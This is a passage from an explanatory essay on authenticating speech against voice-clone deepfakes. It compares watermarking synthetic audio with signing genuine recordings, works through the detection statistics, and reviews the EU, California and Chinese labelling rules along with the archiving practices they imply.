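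A stolen private key is more dangerous than a missing record, because the thief can produce signatures that pass every mathematical check. The owner can withdraw the certificate, but only after noticing the theft. Suppose a thief takes a station's key on 1 March and the station withdraws the certificate on 20 March. Files the thief signs in between may look genuine to anyone who checks them before the 20th. Afterwards, independent time stamps can show that the station signed its older files before the theft.

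Many recordings never pass through a device that can sign them. An ordinary phone call reaches the listener as a stream of sound with no signed file, old tapes carry no signature, and cheap recorders have no signing keys. Somebody can digitise a tape from 1995 and sign the file today, but the signature can only reveal changes made to the file after signing, not whether a forger altered the tape before then.

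### Why a missing mark proves so little

Some generators add no watermark, and anyone who runs an open generator on their own computer can leave out the marking step. Other clips lose their watermark before anyone checks them. The value of finding no watermark therefore depends on what share of synthetic clips still have a detectable one when someone tests them.

In an invented example, 20% of the recordings under suspicion are synthetic, and one genuine recording in 65,536 matches by chance:

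| Synthetic clips with a detectable mark | Chance of synthesis if the detector finds a mark | Chance of synthesis if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 19.2% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 11.1% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 2.4% |

A positive result is strong evidence in every row, provided that nobody has forged the mark. A negative result provides almost no evidence in the first row. The 2.4% in the last row applies to synthetic clips in general. A careful fraudster will choose a generator that doesn't add marks, so the first row may be more accurate for planned fraud even if most companies add them.

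A missing signature is weak evidence of a fake when few genuine recordings are signed. If, for illustration, only 2% of genuine recordings carried a signature, treating every unsigned recording as suspicious would cast doubt on the other 98%, far more than the roughly one third of real clips that people reject in listening tests. A missing signature is meaningful only when a genuine recording would be expected to have one, for example if a broadcaster signs all its interviews and a supposed interview from its website is unsigned.

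### Do marks last longer than audible artifacts?

San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with a conventional detector on speech from Voicebox, a generator that can fill in missing parts of a recording. Both perfectly separated Voicebox's output from untouched recordings. The researchers then passed the genuine recordings through a vocoder, which left traces of synthesis without changing the words. AudioSeal still made no errors. The conventional detector was right 90.7% of the time when Voicebox had generated 90% of each synthetic clip, and 70.4% of the time when it had generated only 30%, which made the synthetic speech sound better.

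The test conditions favoured AudioSeal, since every synthetic clip had a watermark and nobody tried to remove it. But the test shows the main advantage of a watermark over an artifact, which is that watermarks don't get weaker as synthesis improves.

Watermarks can also become outdated. In the original 2024 tests, AudioSeal's detector was right 98% of the time after EnCodec compression. Two years later, Juvela found that other neural codecs removed the mark almost completely. Developers can respond with a stronger watermark, but they can't add it to clips already in circulation. By contrast, laboratories can use a better deepfake detector on old recordings.

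A person can notice an audible artifact during an ordinary phone call, without any cooperation from the forger or the software company. A watermark helps that person only if the generator added it, the phone network preserved it and the phone has software that can find it. Signed provenance depends on whoever publishes the genuine recording, so a broadcaster can start signing its recordings without waiting for forgers or software companies to cooperate.

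## What should be marked, by whom, and how soon?

Makers of speech generators can mark synthetic speech, or broadcasters and makers of recorders can sign genuine speech. Marking works only if whoever supplies the forger's software cooperates. Cooperation is easier to get for signing, because it comes from people who want others to believe their recordings, but many honest people have no way to sign.

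### Marking what is synthetic

The best argument for marking is that a fairly small number of companies make the tools that forgers find most convenient. Players in the 2026 listening game were worst at catching clips from commercial services, so marks would help most on those clips. Marking also does little harm to genuine recordings. Nobody expects a watermark in a voicemail from a real relative, so its absence doesn't make the message suspicious.

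Forgers can evade watermarks by switching to software that doesn't add them. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 voice clones, 700 with services that add watermarks and 300 with software that doesn't. A detector that finds 80% of the marks catches 560 clones. If the fraudsters then make half of those 700 with unmarked software instead, it catches only 280. Marking would still stop many careless forgers, but the careful ones probably do more damage per clone.

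Many forgers would switch to an open-weight generator, whose learned parameters (weights) anybody can download and run, and leave out the marking step. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary guide to its marking rules, encourages developers to put the watermark into the model itself. A forger would then have to retrain the model or find another one. But the copies people have already downloaded will keep producing unmarked speech as long as somebody runs them.

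### Signing what is genuine

A broadcaster that signs every interview gives listeners a way to check anything published under its name, however good the forger's software is.

The trouble starts when people treat a missing signature as a sign of fakery. Let s be the share of genuine recordings that carry a valid signature, and assume that no fake carries one. A missing signature then has a likelihood ratio in favour of "fake" of

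LR = 1 / (1 − s)

| Genuine recordings with a signature | LR of a missing signature | Honest recordings without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 98% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 10% |
| 99% | 100 | 1% |

A missing signature is almost no evidence that a recording is fake until most recording devices sign their files. After that, it counts heavily against honest people whose recordings are still unsigned. They might include someone with an old phone, or a worker who recorded her employer and removed the signed data because it could identify her. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked the drafters of the EU code for clearer privacy rules on signed metadata, arguing that what counts as personal data there is contested.

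But s can also refer to a single publisher's recordings. If a station signs nearly all of its recordings, a missing signature is evidence against an interview attributed to that station, but not against the worker's recording. It therefore seems best to expect signatures only from publishers that have promised them.

### Using both

Marks and signatures can each help where the other fails. Suppose a forger downloads the candidate's signed interview and uses a commercial editor to turn "I won the election" into "I stole the election". If the editor's maker follows the EU code, the software watermarks its output and tries to keep the file's existing metadata. A journalist could then find the watermark and perhaps a record leading back to the station. If the forger instead uses open software and strips the metadata, the journalist will find neither, but the station can still produce its signed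 original.

The combination fails when people have to tell an unmarked fake from an unsigned genuine recording, such as a leaked phone call. Neither policy provides evidence in that case, so people again have to examine the sound and ask where the file came from.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Suppliers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Nobody has to label content from before August. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a large company as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,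 whichever is higher.

The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines robustness as accurate identification after both common alterations and deliberate attacks. For sound, the alterations listed in the code include compression, added noise, voice enhancement, changes in pitch or speed, and playing a clip through a loudspeaker and re-recording it. The attacks it lists include removing a mark, copying it onto other content and regenerating the content without it.

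This is an ambitious list, since neural codecs and room echo have defeated some of the best-known watermarks. But the code's robustness measure doesn't set a minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against their own benchmarks and industry practice. The guidelines also don't require techniques that nobody has developed yet, so a company could apparently comply by using a watermark that a new codec erases, if nothing better is available.

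Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that no single technique currently meets all four requirements, so in most cases they ask for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. Detectors that look for traces of synthesis are optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough.

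Signing the code is voluntary, but the law also binds companies that don't sign. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part on marking, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the voice company Resemble AI.

The rules leave several gaps that matter for voice clones:

- **Open models.** A finished open-source system must mark its output, but Article 50 doesn't cover a developer who publishes only a model. The code merely asks suppliers of open-source systems to mention in the documentation that users shouldn't remove metadata marks.
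- **Private users.** Businesses must tell audiences about deepfakes, but someone who posts one on social media in a purely personal capacity has no such duty under the Act. The generator must still mark the file.
- **Platforms.** The Commission strongly encourages websites that only pass on other people's content to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't require it.

WITNESS asked for stronger rules on open-weight models while the code was still a draft. Such rules seem unlikely to constrain anonymous developers, but they could apply to the established companies whose models those developers might start from.

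### Who may use the detectors?

A watermark that only its maker can read doesn't protect anyone else. Under the EU code, signatories must offer the general public a free detector whenever the public may come across the content. They can restrict access to the detector if safeguards keep the content within a small professional group. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use of a costly detector, but they may never charge the police, regulators, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers or civil society groups.

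Public access also helps forgers, who can submit a clip, check whether the mark is still there, and alter the clip until it isn't. San Roman and colleagues wanted to keep the workings of AudioSeal's detector secret for a similar reason. As a compromise, the code allows companies to offer detection as an online service without releasing the software, and it encourages them to limit how many requests each user can make. Such limits should slow down forgers who need hundreds of attempts but have little effect on those who need only a few.

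IPTC points out that fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can pass queries to the right detector, add a public "signpost" showing which detector to use for the content, or run a shared service.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the act initially applied to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their makers had to add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible or audible one, and provide a public detection tool.

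The state amended the law less than two months later. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, removed the million-user threshold. The law therefore now covers small voice-cloning services that the first version missed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is better because someone using an "AI detection tool" might take a negative result as proof that a human spoke.

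California goes further than the EU on genuine recordings. From 1 January 2027, AB 853, a 2025 amendment, requires large platforms to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data, according to CalMatters. From 1 January 2028, makers of new recording devices must give users the option to include a hidden disclosure in their recordings. The National Law Review notes that these devices include voice recorders, and that AB 853 also covers websites that offer model weights for download. These websites are one of the few places where regulators can reach open-weight generators.

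China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* have applied since 1 September 2025, nearly a year before the other two laws. They call for both a notice people can perceive, which for sound can be a spoken statement or a distinctive rhythm, and hidden information in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that is, may be or appears to be synthetic. A user can ask for a file without the perceptible notice, but the service must keep a record for at least six months.

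| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking duty began | 2 August 2026 (2 December for existing systems) | 2 August 2026 (30 September for smaller generators) | 1 September 2025 |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must look for provenance data from 2027 | Must check metadata and warn users |
| Makers of recorders | No duty under Article 50 | Must offer a hidden disclosure from 2028 | No duty under the labelling measures |

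The EU's drafters seem to have focused more on watermarks, and China's on labels and platforms. Chinese platforms must act on a metadata label if a file has one, but the label is easy to strip out. Watermarks are harder to remove, though in Europe a listener may never learn of one unless somebody checks for it.

### Do people notice labels and believe them?

Labels have to reach people who aren't checking whether a recording is synthetic. Under the EU code, businesses should therefore begin an audio deepfake with a short spoken disclaimer, in the language of the recording or in English, and repeat it at intervals in longer recordings where appropriate. Someone who reposts ten seconds from the middle may still leave out the disclaimer, and a listener who doesn't know English may not understand one in English.

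Some evidence suggests that people respond to labels once they notice them. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli cites findings that people engage significantly less with media when they know AI generated it. But people may engage less with a clip without disbelieving it. Altay and Gilardi (2024) measured belief more directly, in two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain. Labelling a news headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, even if it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling the headline false.

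That result is for text, so it may not carry over to a familiar voice. But it suggests that people treat "AI-generated" as a mild reason for doubt rather than as information about how the content was made. This would be unfair to the woman with motor neurone disease who speaks through a clone of her own voice, because an accurate label on her message might still make listeners trust her less.

A reassuring label may have less effect. The "verified source" labels in Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment had no clear effect, but they were assigned at random, so ignoring them was sensible. We would need an experiment with labels that are usually right to learn whether a broadcaster's signature makes people believe its recordings.

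### A call, a clip and a court case

On a phone call, neither policy offers much protection yet, and calling back on a known number remains the better defence. The listener has only a few seconds and no file to inspect, so the phone would have to check the sound automatically. The Commission wants detectors that can do this, ideally on a person's own device, but a fraudster can choose a generator that doesn't add marks. Article 50 also requires AI systems that talk directly to people to say they are artificial, unless this is obvious. This will help people recognise a company's automated assistant, but a criminal is unlikely to comply. Signing the caller's live speech would be more useful in principle, but the ultrasound system tested so far rejected most genuine calls with some common codecs.

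A newsroom is in a much better position. If an anonymous account sends an editor the clip of the candidate saying "I stole the election," the editor has perhaps an hour to run several detectors and ask the station for its original. A missing watermark would mean little, so comparing the clip with the signed original is the more valuable check.

Running many detectors also creates a statistical problem. If each wrongly finds a mark in 1% of unmarked clips, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 detectors raises a false alarm is

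1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With a false-alarm rate of one in 65,536, the chance is only 0.08%. A detector that is accurate enough on its own may therefore be too inaccurate for a shared service. The companies that connect their detectors by February 2027 will need much stricter thresholds than the 1% Juvela used in his tests.

If the clip came from a private meeting that no station recorded, the editor has no original to compare it with and has to judge it by its source, as journalists have always had to do with such recordings.

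A court has more time, and can order people to hand over devices and files. Under the EU code, users can download a detector's result as a signed document that contains at least the file's hash value, the time, and an identifier for the detector. The result must also indicate, where feasible, whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or some other technique. The other side can then confirm which file was tested and repeat the test.

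But a test can be repeated only while the detector exists. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still read the old marks. If the company closes without a replacement, it hands its detector to the market surveillance authorities in confidence. A defendant who wants to test a clip in 2035 might then depend on an authority's willingness to run the check. Defence experts are not among those guaranteed free and unlimited access, although they can use any detector open to the public. It would be fairer if courts had the right to order a test on behalf of either side.

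### Why the order of events matters

Ideally, marks would become common while people can still recognize most fakes by ear, so that listeners always have some protection. That did not happen for short, clean clips in English. In 2024, about two years before the EU's marking duty began, listeners could barely tell ElevenLabs clones from real people. Speakers of languages with poorer synthetic speech may have more time.

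Marks on new synthetic speech can spread quickly, since a company that runs its generator online can add a watermark for all its users in one update. Signing at the point of recording is slower because people have to replace their devices. Suppose that from the start of 2028 every new recorder in California could sign, and that people replaced a quarter of the remaining old ones each year. After t years, the share of recorders that can sign would be

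share = 1 − 0.75ᵗ

This gives 44% at the start of 2030, 76% at the start of 2033 and 90% at the start of 2036. The share of signed recordings could be far lower, because the law only requires an option to sign. If people switched it on for half of their recordings, half would still be unsigned even after every device had been replaced.

Publishers are therefore the obvious place to start. A broadcaster can sign its finished programmes without new microphones, and its reputation gives the signature some meaning. Police forces could do the same with interview recordings. On these figures, a general presumption against unsigned recordings from private phones would be premature for at least another decade.

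### Recordings that will never carry a mark

Nearly every recording from before 2026 has neither a watermark nor a signature from the time of recording. The best substitute is usually a custody record, which lists who held the recording, when they passed it on and what they did to it. The record is more useful the sooner it starts. If the police record a file's hash value when they seize a phone, for example, the hash will reveal only changes made after that.

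Retained originals can fill some of that gap. An expert can examine the physical properties of a cassette from 1995, for example. Independent copies also help. If a station's archive, a listener's home tape and a newspaper transcript from the same week all agree, a forger would have had to alter all three.

Archives can also protect old recordings against future forgeries by creating proof now of what the recordings contain. They can calculate a hash value for each file, combine the values in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single value remains. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) files, this takes 20 rounds. An independent service then adds a signed time stamp to the final value. To prove later that a file was in the collection, the archive needs to supply only 20 other hash values, one for each round, without the other files.

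A time stamp from December 2026 would prove that a file existed by then, so a court in 2040 could rule out every generator released after that date. Some of the forgeries that were possible in 2026 may be easy to detect by 2040. Each year of delay adds another year of better generators that an examiner would have to consider, so archives have good reason to start time-stamping before they have finished deciding which recordings matter.
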